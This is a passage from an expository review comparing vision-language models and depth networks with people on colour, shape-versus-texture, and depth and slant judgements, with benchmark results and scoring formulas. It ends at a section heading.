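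Some newer models do report remembered colours. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) showed models black-and-white line drawings and asked "What color is the [object] in the image?" GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named a colour the drawing did not have in 15% to 25% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and the 173 human participants never did. The models made no such mistakes with plain shapes, which have no usual colour.

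The researchers also coloured in part of each drawing. When 20% of an object had its usual colour, all five models named that colour for most objects, while people still answered "white" about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore relied more on what it knew about objects than its perfect score on uncoloured drawings suggests.

Photographs complicate the scoring, because someone who says that the banana in an old black-and-white photograph is yellow is giving a reasonable scene answer. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) asked three small open VLMs for the colour of objects in greyscale photographs and counted only "grey" as correct. The models said "grey" between 15% and 23% of the time. Remembered colour doesn't fully explain their other answers, since one of the models, PaliGemma, was right only 4% of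 the time when asked directly for an object's typical colour.

These memories needn't come from the language model. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an object's usual colour from a vision encoder's response to a greyscale photograph. With DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without text, the probe was right 44% of the time for kinds of object it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for always naming the most common colour.

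### Current models on colour

Watanabe's October 2026 data include several colour and brightness illusions. The table gives *D*, the share of side answers that followed the illusion when the question was about how the picture looked. A *D* of 0.5 means no effect.

| Illusion | Haiku 5.5, no thinking | Haiku 5.5, thinking | Sonnet 5.5, no thinking | Sonnet 5.5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous contrast (greys) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
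| Colour contrast | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Checker shadow | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| White's effect | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Haiku's 0.00 for colour contrast is odd. It means that the surroundings did determine the answer, but in the opposite direction from people.

The row for White's effect is the most informative. Grey bars on black stripes look lighter than identical ones on white stripes, even when most of their edge touches white. The textbook rule that a patch looks darker next to white would often give the wrong answer here, and in all four settings the models followed the illusion less consistently than they did for ordinary contrast. This fits the earlier suggestion, about the Müller-Lyer lines, that the models apply learned rules to the picture. The models were also worse at detecting real differences in this figure (82% correct, against 96% for ordinary contrast),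 which could account for part of the result.

Because these patterns are flat, they reveal little about colour constancy in a scene. Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, tested whether models can work out the colour of the light itself. They rendered a standard colour chart under light ranging from orange (2,700 kelvin) to bluish (10,000 kelvin) and asked for the light's colour temperature. On average, GPT-5.4 was off by 715 kelvin, Claude Opus 4.7 by 978 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1,056. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered 5,500 for all 27 images.

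Familiarity with the chart helped some of the models. When Yue and colleagues replaced its colours with random ones, GPT-5.4's average error doubled to 1,417 kelvin and Gemini's rose to 1,793, but Claude's fell to 752. Large errors wouldn't rule out colour constancy, because, as Heidari-Gorji and colleagues point out, people can have good colour constancy and still be poor at judging the colour of the light.

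In another of the tests, models named each colour patch under five kinds of light. They gave a patch its most frequent name 68% to 85% of the time, but this consistency doesn't show colour constancy. The patches had no scene around them, so nothing in the image revealed the lighting and the models can't have corrected for it. The names were also often wrong, and one small Qwen model called nearly every warm-toned patch brown.

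In *AppCon-Bench*, a related test of gloss and metal (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026), models and people judged which of two rendered objects was made of the same material as a third. When the lighting differed, the best of 12 open models, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 79.9% of the time and people 77.3%. When the shape differed, the model was right 74.1% of the time and people 83.1%. At least one current model can therefore allow for lighting about as well as people when it judges a material. Neither this test nor the colour charts show whether current models would call the athlete's uniform red.

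### Pictures built from coloured stripes

All these cases allow two sensible descriptions of a colour, but with spatial colour mixing, models often fail to give any sensible description. The technique breaks up the colours of a photograph into fine stripes or a grid. For example, neighbouring red, green and blue stripes of the right strengths blend into grey when seen from far enough away, as the dots of a screen do. The pixel values change enormously, but people can usually still tell what the picture shows.

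Basoc and colleagues made eight versions of this effect, each with adjustable strength, and tested nine models from the Gemma 3, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL families in March 2026. The models identified animals almost perfectly in the original photographs. Even the weakest distortions reduced their accuracy to around 50%, although the prompt listed all 19 possible animals. A larger language model didn't reliably help. Some replies had little to do with the picture, such as one model's answer that "a dog" had painted an artwork.

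Sixty-one people, who saw each animal picture for three seconds, did much better than the average of the nine models, and their accuracy fell more slowly as the distortion increased. The gap between people and the best model may be smaller. Part of the human advantage may also be optical, since the eye blurs fine stripes together before the brain interprets them.

Basoc and colleagues applied a similar blur to the distorted images by shrinking them to an eighth of their size and enlarging them again, which averages neighbouring pixels. This raised the accuracy of one Gemma model by more than 30% on some strong distortions, but barely improved it on a pattern of repeating red, green and blue stripes.

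They also gave GPT-5-mini a tool for running code, which it could have used to blur the images itself. Its accuracy didn't improve, and they conclude that the model fails to recognise when its perception is unreliable. However, one version of the test required the model to use the tool, so it may also have been unable to identify which operation would help.

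## Shape or texture: which cue decides what an object is called

In most of the colour tests, only the object's colour was in doubt. Researchers can also put the object's name in doubt by making images that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another.

The best-known set of such images comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). It was made with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image shows a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

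### The cue-conflict test

The set contains 1,280 images in 16 categories, such as bear, bottle, car and clock. Manufactured objects seldom have a distinctive surface, so the "texture" of a bottle is a picture full of bottles. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four networks they tested could classify before the repainting.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions asked for a subjective impression and added, "There is no right or wrong answer". The score is the shape bias, which leaves out every answer that matches neither cue:

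shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a model names the shape of 45 images, the texture of 30 and something else for 25, its shape bias is 45/75 = 60%. People scored 96% and ResNet-50 scored 22%. The other three networks scored between 17% and 43%.

The networks' reliance on texture came largely from their training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, a ResNet-50 trained on the result had a shape bias of 81%. In ordinary photographs, small patches are often enough to identify the category. A network that could only use patches of up to 33 × 33 pixels, too small to show most whole objects, had the right label among its five highest-ranked labels for 86% of ImageNet photographs.

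*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) repeated the test on several kinds of image classifier and found that the choice between shape and texture differed greatly from one object to another, which these averages don't show.

### Vision-language models and their encoders

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the same images to VLMs. In the question-answering task, the model picked which of the 16 categories best described the image. In the captioning task, it wrote a short description, and a program chose the category closest in meaning.

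In question answering, most models had a shape bias between 52.9% and 73.8%. GPT-4V scored 47.9% and refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, though refusals don't count towards the shape bias. Captioning gave similar results. The models that could do both tasks averaged 63.9% in captioning and 61.6% in question answering, though two models scored below 40% in captioning. These VLMs were much closer to people than ResNet-50 was, but they still followed texture far more often than people do.

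Most of the models used a version of CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, as their vision encoder. The version that many of them used has a shape bias of about 60% without a language model attached. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that joining an encoder to a language model tends to move the answers towards shape, but their direct comparisons don't support this very well. Of 11 VLMs, five had a higher shape bias than their own encoder and six had a lower one. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Most of the rise in shape bias from ResNet-50's 22% was therefore already present in the encoder.

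The VLMs and their encoders made partly different mistakes, so the language model still affected individual answers. Gavrikov and colleagues measured how three of the models divided their confidence among the 16 options. Nearly all of it went to one option, and the second choice usually didn't match the other cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two options were the shape and the texture for only 18% of images. The researchers take this to mean that the encoder passes on both cues and the language model then discards one. High confidence doesn't establish that, since the encoder might already have lost the weaker cue. Changing the prompt is a better test because it leaves the encoder's output the same.

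### Asking for shape or texture

Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same sentence with "texture" in place of "shape". They also had a language model write new prompts, gave it the shape bias and accuracy each prompt produced, and had it write more.

InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68% with the neutral question. Other prompts shifted it towards texture, to as low as 49%, but raised it to only 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The search for prompts used the test images, so both extremes might be milder on new images.

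Gavrikov and colleagues suggest this is because the models already use shape by default, so asking for shape requests what they were already doing, while asking for texture draws on information they had but weren't using. People show the same asymmetry. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, telling people to go by shape changed almost nothing, but telling them to go by texture lowered their shape bias from 96% to about 70%.

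A default doesn't explain why InternVL's shape bias reached only 72%, well short of the human 96%. Altering the images had a much larger effect than prompting. Random noise, which hides fine surface detail, raised the model's shape bias to 92%, and cutting the images into small squares and shuffling them lowered it to 6%. Unlike a prompt, these changes destroy one of the cues. In many of the original images, the texture may make the shape hard to recognise, in which case telling the model to look for the shape wouldn't help much.

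All these VLMs date from 2023 and early 2024, and there seem to be no published shape-bias scores for the leading models of 2026. The newer experiments in earlier sections did not test shape against texture. Xie and Alanwar's purple banana sets a word against a colour, and the stripes in Basoc and colleagues' animal pictures break up edges as well as surfaces.

### Problems with the images and the ratio

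There are good reasons to doubt the scores. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that style transfer doesn't separate the two cues cleanly. A "texture" made of clocks or bottles contains pieces of their outlines, so it also carries information about shape. One cue can also obscure the other. In a picture that combines a keyboard's shape with an elephant's skin, the keyboard is unrecognisable, so "elephant" is the only reasonable answer and isn't evidence that the model prefers texture.

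In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture also fills the background and so covers more of the image than the object does. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background, and shape bias rose substantially across 86 vision networks. The rise was about as large as the rise from training on repainted photographs, though the networks themselves had not changed.

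The human score may also be too high. Burgert and colleagues note that participants answered by clicking on icons, which show an object's outline and may have biased them towards shape. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues in cue-conflict images and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people often can't tell what a texture is meant to be, some of the 96% reflects illegible textures. That would also help explain why people told to go by texture still mostly chose the shape.

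The ratio has a problem of its own, which would remain even with perfect images. Suppose one model names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while another names them in 80% and 20%:

8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

Two models can have the same shape bias even if one recognises neither cue in 90% of the images and the other always recognises one of them. A model's shape bias can also rise without the model getting any better at using shape. If it keeps naming the shape in 20% of images while its texture answers fall from 30% to 10%, its shape bias rises from 40% to 67%.

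Gavrikov and colleagues reduce this problem by also reporting the share of images for which a model named either cue. Multiplying that share by the shape bias gives the share of shape answers, and the order of the models changes:

| Model, question answering | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 61% | 28% | 11% |
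| InternVL-Chat 1.2+ | 61.1% | 55% | 35% | 9% |
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 33% | 36% | 30% |

InstructBLIP has the highest shape bias of the VLMs in the study because it seldom named the texture, although both InternVL models named the shape more often.

Measured shape bias also depends on which labels count as permitted answers. Kim and colleagues report that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% when they could use all their labels. When the scoring considered only the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images.

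### Testing each cue separately

As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images that each contain only one cue. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, appear as shapes without their texture, and ten others, such as strawberry and brain coral, appear as patterns without an outline. People agreed much more about what these images showed, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

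The score for each image is 1 divided by the correct label's position in the network's full ranking of labels. The network's shape sensitivity is the average score over all the shape images. If the correct labels for three images ranked first, second and fourth, for example, the sensitivity would be (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way, so a network can score high or low on both. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

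The standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, which is almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. CLIP-type image encoders leaned significantly towards shape, which fits the idea that much of the shape bias in VLMs comes from their encoders. Kim and colleagues tested only vision networks and encoders, not complete VLMs.

REFINED-BIAS is a better test of whether a network can recognise each cue, but it doesn't really test which cue decides the label when they conflict. Someone who identified every shape and every texture would get a preference of 0.5, yet might still name the shape whenever the two conflicted. The preference also depends on the chosen categories, because making the ten textures easier would make every network look more texture-biased. Some kind of conflict image is still necessary to find out what a model calls an ambiguous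 object.

### How much ordinary recognition depends on each cue

A network that follows texture when texture and shape conflict may still depend mostly on shape in ordinary photographs, where the two cues agree. Burgert and colleagues tested this by removing one cue at a time and measuring how much of its accuracy each network kept. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them.

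When Burgert and colleagues removed texture from images, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall shape but leaves large parts whole. With a 6 × 6 grid, which breaks up the parts too, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and not on texture.

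Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. In July 2026 they proposed a common scale for the damage. For each set of images, they calculate *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, using a fixed set of simple image features:

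damage = 1 − *J*(altered images) / *J*(original images)

If *J* falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. They then compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

The objection is fair, but the matching may not be the only cause of the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed both operations. Ordinary blurring softens edges as well as texture, which is why Burgert and colleagues preferred their filter. Some of the loss from blurring may therefore be a loss of shape. The damage scale also depends on the chosen features, which may not capture what a network uses. It is still unclear whether these networks rely more on texture or on local shape.

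### Whole shapes and visual anagrams

The local shape of an ear is still a small part of the picture, and a model could name many animals from such parts without registering how they fit together. Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a model can't pass this way. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a model can tell them apart only by the arrangement.

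A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, guessing would succeed 1/9 × 1/9 = 1.2% of the time. Networks that see only small patches scored between 1% and 6%, which suggests that the seams between the pieces don't reveal the animals' identities.

The best of the 86 networks came close to human performance. They were transformers, the type of network used in most VLM encoders, trained on either images with text (SigLIP and EVA-CLIP) or images alone (DINOv2). One SigLIP encoder got 78% of the pairs right, while a transformer of the same size trained on category labels got 24%. The two classified ImageNet photographs about equally well. DINOv2's result shows that a network can learn whole shapes without text.

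Doshi and colleagues also tested how DINOv2 does this. When they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the model's score dropped sharply. When they blocked those nearby exchanges and left the distant ones, the score changed little.

Shape bias and the anagram score are correlated (r = 0.64), but training on repainted photographs raised shape bias a great deal and barely changed the anagram score. This training seems to teach a network to disregard texture more than to recognise whole shapes, so the jump in shape bias from 22% to 81% that Geirhos and colleagues found may be weak evidence of better whole-shape recognition.

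The same caution applies to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, October 2026), which tested two ways of using language models to help train ordinary image classifiers. In one, the classifier learned to treat two categories as similar when their written descriptions were similar. In the other, its image features passed through a frozen part of a language model before classification. Both methods moved the answers on cue-conflict images from texture towards shape.

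If this holds up, text can change which visual cue a network prefers even when it describes whole categories rather than individual pictures. That might partly explain why encoders trained on captions have a higher shape bias than ResNet-50. The evidence from the descriptions is cleaner, because inserting a piece of a language model also adds layers and came with a different training algorithm. Gowda and colleagues found that both methods made classifiers more accurate on repainted images, so the shift is probably not just a loss of texture recognition. An anagram test would show whether the shift extends to whole shapes.

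### Whether "elephant" is a wrong answer

Measuring the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler gives the physical answer, but no measurement can determine whether the repainted cat is a cat. The image has a cat's outline and an elephant's surface texture, so a model that answers "elephant" departs from how people usually name such images but doesn't misreport a measurement. There is no clear scene answer either, because no real animal looks like this.

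The human habit of naming objects by shape is still a sensible guide in many cases. Someone who asks what is in a photograph of a zebra-print sofa wants to hear "a sofa". But if only a patch of striped fur is visible between the reeds, texture is the only cue available. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images rely more on texture and networks trained on medical images more on colour, presumably because those cues are informative there. Texture also helps to show how a surface slants, so a model that learned to ignore it could become worse at judging slant as well as at naming objects. Kim and colleagues found that the versions of ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

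The question can be worded so that it has a right answer. For a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, "elephant" is wrong if the question is whose outline it is, but right if the question is whose skin it is. By that standard, the models look worse in the steering results than in their scores on the neutral question. Even with the most effective prompt for texture, about half of InternVL-Chat 1.1's answers that named either the shape or the texture named the shape. People told to go by texture named the shape even more often, though, and in some images neither they nor the model may have been able to make out the texture.

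A model that isn't limited to one label can avoid choosing between shape and texture by answering "a cat with the skin of an elephant". The VLMs rarely gave answers like this in their captions. InternVL-Chat 1.1 mentioned exactly one of the 16 categories in 75% of its captions and none in 19%, which leaves 6% that mentioned two or more. The request for a short description probably discouraged longer answers. Both parts of the cat answer are true, whereas a full answer about an illusion of length has to say that the lines look different and then correct that by adding that they are equal.

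## Depth and size: the flat picture or the scene it shows

Texture helps people judge the layout of a scene as well as name the things in it. The dots on a polka-dot curtain look round when the curtain faces the viewer and like narrow ovals when it hangs at an angle. If a surface turns away from the viewer by an angle σ, a small circle on it appears as an oval whose short side is cos σ times its long side. At 60°, cos σ is 0.5, so the oval is twice as long as it is wide. But a curtain that faces the viewer and is printed with such ovals would produce the same picture, so a viewer can work out the angle from the picture only by assuming that the real dots are round.

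### Depth cues and their assumptions

The same difficulty affects every photograph. A point in the image could lie at any distance along the camera's line of sight, so countless scenes would produce the same picture, including a flat print of the photograph held in front of the lens. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, call the step from two dimensions to three "fundamentally underdetermined". People settle on one scene using depth cues, each of which relies on an assumption about the world.

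| Cue in the picture | What people infer | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective: lines converge | The surface recedes towards the point where they meet | The lines are parallel in the scene |
| Texture gradient: marks shrink and flatten | The surface slants away | The marks are alike and evenly spread |
| Occlusion: one outline interrupts another | The interrupted object is farther away | It continues behind the other one |
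| Shading: brightness changes gradually | The surface curves | The paint is uniform and the light comes from a particular direction, usually above |

These assumptions mostly hold in photographs of real places, and a VLM needs something like them to answer questions about the scene. They cause errors when the question is about the flat picture. In Shepard's tables, for instance, two tabletops with identical outlines look different in shape because people see them receding in different directions. A viewer with no sense of depth would compare the outlines correctly, but couldn't tell which of two cars that appear the same size in a photograph of a road is actually bigger.

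### Slant from polka dots

Todd, Thaler and Dijkstra (2005), in *The effects of field of view on the perception of 3D slant*, studied one cue by itself by showing people textured surfaces that meet in a fold, either convex, like the ridge of a roof seen from outside, or concave, like an open book. The researchers measured gain, the judged slant divided by the true slant. Gain was higher when the texture was more regular and when the field of view, the angle that the picture takes up in front of the eye, was wider.

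*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of about 0.56 for polka dots, so people would typically judge a slant of 50° to be about 28°. They told convex from concave correctly 86% of the time overall, but did no better than chance when the field of view was only 5°. Convex surfaces also looked steeper than concave ones with the same slant.

Zhang and colleagues made similar pictures for VLMs, with random dots and no shading, colour or outline to help. Ten slants, ten fields of view and two kinds of fold gave 200 combinations, each drawn with 12 different dot patterns. The models had to estimate the physical slant, the real angle of the surfaces:

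physical slant = optical slant − field of view / 4 (convex)

physical slant = optical slant + field of view / 4 (concave)

Optical slant is a surface's angle relative to the line of sight, and it determines how flat the dots look. With an optical slant of 40° and a field of view of 40°, the physical slant is 30° for a convex fold and 50° for a concave one. To recover the physical slant, a model therefore has to determine which way the surface folds and how wide the view is, as well as how flat the dots look.

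### A few favourite angles

Zhang and colleagues first tested six families of open models, whose median errors were above 40°. The models could answer with any angle from −90° (the deepest valley) to +90° (the sharpest ridge), but most of their answers were 0°, 45° or −45°, and a model often gave the same number in more than half of its replies. When asked only whether the fold was convex or concave, the models were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing.

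Changing the prompt made no consistent difference. Some prompts explained how slant distorts the dots, and others included four example pictures with their correct angles. Moondream, a small model, copied the −23° that a prompt had given as an example of the answer format. One prompt told the models that people underestimate slant and said they could use this to adjust their estimates. It didn't specify whether to imitate the human error or correct for it, but this hardly matters for models whose answers barely depend on the picture.

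Newer models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 400 pictures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45° for 301 of the pictures, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 0° for 274. The GPT models' answers varied more, but no model's answers accounted for more than 16% of the variation in the true slant. Accuracy on the direction of the fold ranged from 46% to 58%.

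The prompt described two surfaces forming a fold and asked for its angle, so the flatness of the page doesn't justify answering 0°. The other numbers the models favoured don't even fit the flat page. The errors also differ from people's. People's estimates are too low, but they rise as the surface gets steeper, so a constant −45° matches neither the scene nor how it looks to people. The VLMs that named the same dot number from both ends of the column in the Watanabe illusion may have had similar difficulty expressing a quantity.

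### What the encoder passes on

The slant does reach the language model. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear probes to the vectors that the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B passes to the language model. The probes identified the direction of the fold 96% of the time. Their estimates of the physical slant had an average error of 14.5°, compared with 48.3° for the model's own replies. For two other VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma, the probes' error was about 10°. The researchers conclude that the failure occurs when the language model turns the slant into a number.

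They suggest two reasons, which they call speculative. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, which doesn't directly teach them that "42" is a better answer than "10" when the truth is 43. The models may also fall back on a default when most of the usual depth cues are missing, much as people's sense of distance drifts towards a resting value without any cues.

As with the Watanabe illusion, probes trained on the correct answers can't show whether the encoder has a human-like bias, because they learn to correct for it. One could check by training a probe only on wide fields of view and then applying it to narrow ones. If its estimates became too low, the encoder would share at least one of the human biases.

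Zhang and colleagues also found that in Chameleon, a model that processes images and text in a single network, probes could recover the slant from the image's vectors in most layers but not in the last one. This is weaker evidence than they suggest that the final step towards language discards the slant, because a model of this kind writes its reply at later positions in the sequence, which draw on the image's vectors in earlier layers. The slant could disappear from those vectors in the last layer without affecting the reply.

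Fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2,000 pictures labeled with their true slants, adjusting only some of the attention weights where the model combines image and text. They tested it on the other 400.

| Passes through the training pictures | 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 48.3° | 18.9° | 5.6° | 4.7° |
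| Number of different answers | 3 | 38 | 70 | 171 |
| Uses of the most common answer | 208 | 114 | 30 | 10 |

Accuracy on the direction of the fold rose from 50% to 96.8%, higher than the 86% people achieved. Since the training did not change the encoder, its output must already have contained enough information for an error of less than 5°.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the model still favoured certain numbers after 100 passes, but by then the effect was slight. The test pictures have 200 different true slants, so a perfect model would give 200 different answers, not 400. A more serious limitation is that the test and training pictures share these 200 slants and differ only in their dots. The model could therefore have learned which angles occur in the set. Testing it on angles in between would show whether it can estimate slant in general.

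### What the training target determines

An earlier experiment on the same task suggests that whether a network makes human-like errors can depend on what it learns to do. In *On Human-like Biases in Convolutional Neural Networks for the Perception of Slant*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on pictures of polka-dot surfaces. Zhang and colleagues report that networks trained to reconstruct the pictures showed several of the human biases when the researchers used a simple linear formula to estimate slant from the networks' internal vectors. Networks trained to output the true slant did not show these biases.

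A plausible reason is that a network can reconstruct a picture by representing how the dots look, without separating the effects of slant and field of view. It has to separate them to output the true slant.

So developers can partly choose which answer a model gives by choosing its training target. Training on true slants leads to the scene answer. Human judgements are the most direct target for the apparent answer, and Kubota and colleagues used them to train the illusion networks described in the first section. Training on reconstruction needs no human judgements, but it produces human-like answers less reliably. Gomez-Villa and colleagues' image-repair networks also learned without human judgements, and some shifted the greys of the Dungeon illusion in the opposite direction from people.

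The training target doesn't explain every error that models share with people, though. Even after training on true slants, Qwen2.5-VL-3B confused convex and concave folds more often when the field of view was narrow, as people do. A narrow view contains less of the texture gradient, so any observer would find the folds harder to tell apart.

### Distances in ordinary photographs

Polka-dot folds are unusual pictures, and a model might do better with the full set of cues in a photograph. Depth estimators are networks that output a depth for every pixel of an image, and many learn from measured distances. They have no language model, so their errors can't come from difficulty putting numbers into words.

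Kubota and Fukiage compared 64 depth estimators with people on 654 photographs of indoor scenes. They marked eight points in each photograph and asked people how many metres away each one was. After removing outliers they had 742 participants, with about 19 estimates per point. A simple curve captures the overall trend, although it accounts for only about 47% of the variation in people's judgements:

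judged distance = 2.37 × (true distance)^0.543 − 0.81

According to this formula, people on average overestimate short distances and underestimate long ones, judging a point 2 metres away to be 2.6 metres away and a point 8 metres away to be 6.5 metres away. A point at the bottom of the image also seemed over four metres closer than a point at the top at the same true distance.

Although they were trained on true distances, most of the estimators that output metres also compressed long distances, but less than people did. Their bias towards placing points low in the image closer was much weaker than people's. Kubota and Fukiage suggest that distant parts of a photograph contain less reliable cues, so both people and networks rely more on typical distances, which are usually shorter.

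Both people and networks also tended to make larger errors on mirrors and windows. Part of the difficulty is that a mirror has two defensible depths, that of the glass and that of the reflected room. A television screen and a wall with a painted landscape also have two. "How far away is the tree?" could mean the distance to the wall or the distance to the tree in the painted scene, and a robot that has to avoid the wall needs the distance to the wall.

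### Accuracy and human-likeness

Two sets of estimates can agree simply because both are close to the truth. To find out whether people and networks make the same errors, Kubota and Fukiage used a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that the truth itself explains:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₜ r₂ₜ) / √((1 − r₁ₜ²)(1 − r₂ₜ²))

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two sets of estimates, and *r*₁ₜ and *r*₂ₜ are their correlations with the true distances. When the researchers split the participants into two random groups, the groups' average estimates correlated at 0.895 with each other and at 0.674 with the true distances. The partial correlation is (0.895 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) = 0.81, so the two groups made very similar errors.

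The similarity between people's errors and networks' errors was mostly between 0.15 and 0.2, and the highest value was about 0.4. The errors of networks that output distances in metres were more similar to each other, averaging 0.42. Learning true distances from photographs therefore leads to some human-like errors, but mainly to errors typical of networks.

More accurate networks were slightly more human-like, but only by some measures of accuracy. Raw error in metres had no clear relationship with human-likeness. After the researchers rescaled each network's output to fit the true distances as well as possible, error and human-likeness correlated at −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.58 to −0.15). The trend was clearer for separate components of the errors, such as how much each photograph seemed tilted or stretched.

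Training data may explain much of this trend. Networks trained only on street scenes did badly on indoor photographs and also made less human-like errors there. Among the networks trained on the indoor set, Kubota and Fukiage found that the better ones differed little in how human-like their errors were.

The results were different in a larger benchmark from December 2025, which compared 69 depth estimators with the judgements of about 3,000 people, at 16 points in each of 654 indoor photographs and 652 street photographs taken from a car. On the street photographs, human-likeness rose with accuracy among networks less accurate than people (the correlation between error and human-likeness was −0.56) and fell with accuracy among networks more accurate than people (+0.69). These correlations are for rescaled outputs. Networks that output metres directly showed the same pattern, but too weakly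 to be reliable.

The most accurate networks converged on similar errors, which differed from people's. How human-like a network was on one set of photographs was also a poor predictor of how human-like it was on the other. Greater accuracy seems to make a poor network more human-like, but beyond roughly the human level it can make a network less so.

The fall isn't mathematically necessary, because a partial correlation ignores the size of the errors. A network with tiny errors could still get a high score if those errors followed the human pattern. But the size of the errors matters to someone who wants to know how far away things look. A network that correctly places an object at 8 metres can't also report the 6.5 metres that people see unless it gives two answers.

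### Misleading photographs

People misjudge distances in the photographs discussed so far, but other photographs suggest a completely wrong scene. *IllusionBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes 597 of these, along with classic illusions and ordinary pictures. In one, a man with his mouth open seems about to drink from an enormous beer can, but it is an ordinary can that someone else is holding close to the camera.

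The trick works because an object's height in a photograph is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. A 12-centimetre can 30 centimetres from the camera appears as tall as a 1.8-metre man 4.5 metres away, since 12/30 = 180/450. The can and the man's mouth also line up, and people tend to assume that things that touch in a picture are the same distance away.

In such photographs, the apparent answer differs from the scene answer, unlike in the picture of equally large cars. The can looks gigantic but is ordinary in the scene. *IllusionBench* marks the scene answer as correct, so it counts "The man is drinking from the can" as false.

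Its models date from 2024 or earlier. The best was GPT-4o, and two people answered the same kinds of questions on a sample of 200 images from the whole set:

| | Ordinary pictures | Misleading photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, true or false | 85.3% | 80.8% |
| People, true or false | 97.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o, multiple choice | 82.6% | 76.2% |
| People, multiple choice | 92.8% | 87.1% |

GPT-4o did worse than the two people on the misleading photographs, but it trailed them by about as much or more on ordinary pictures. Misleading depth cues therefore don't seem to have hurt it more than they hurt people, although two people are too few for a precise comparison. Some of the weaker models' scores reflect a bias in how they answer rather than a misreading of depth. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 43% of the true-or-false questions right, the same score as always answering "true", and nearly all its mistakes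 were answering "true" when the correct answer was "false".

Even GPT-4o's score may overstate how well it understood the scenes, because some answers are easy to guess. One question about the beer can asks what causes the illusion and offers four options: the can is closer to the camera, the man is a giant, the can is digitally altered, or the sky is artificially coloured. Someone who has never seen the photograph would probably choose the first. Giving the models the questions without the pictures would show how often they can guess correctly. A stricter test would add similar photographs in which the unlikely scene is real, such as a man next to a giant promotional beer can. A model that relies on the usual size of cans would get those wrong, while one that uses the depth cues could get both kinds right.

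## Which answer people want

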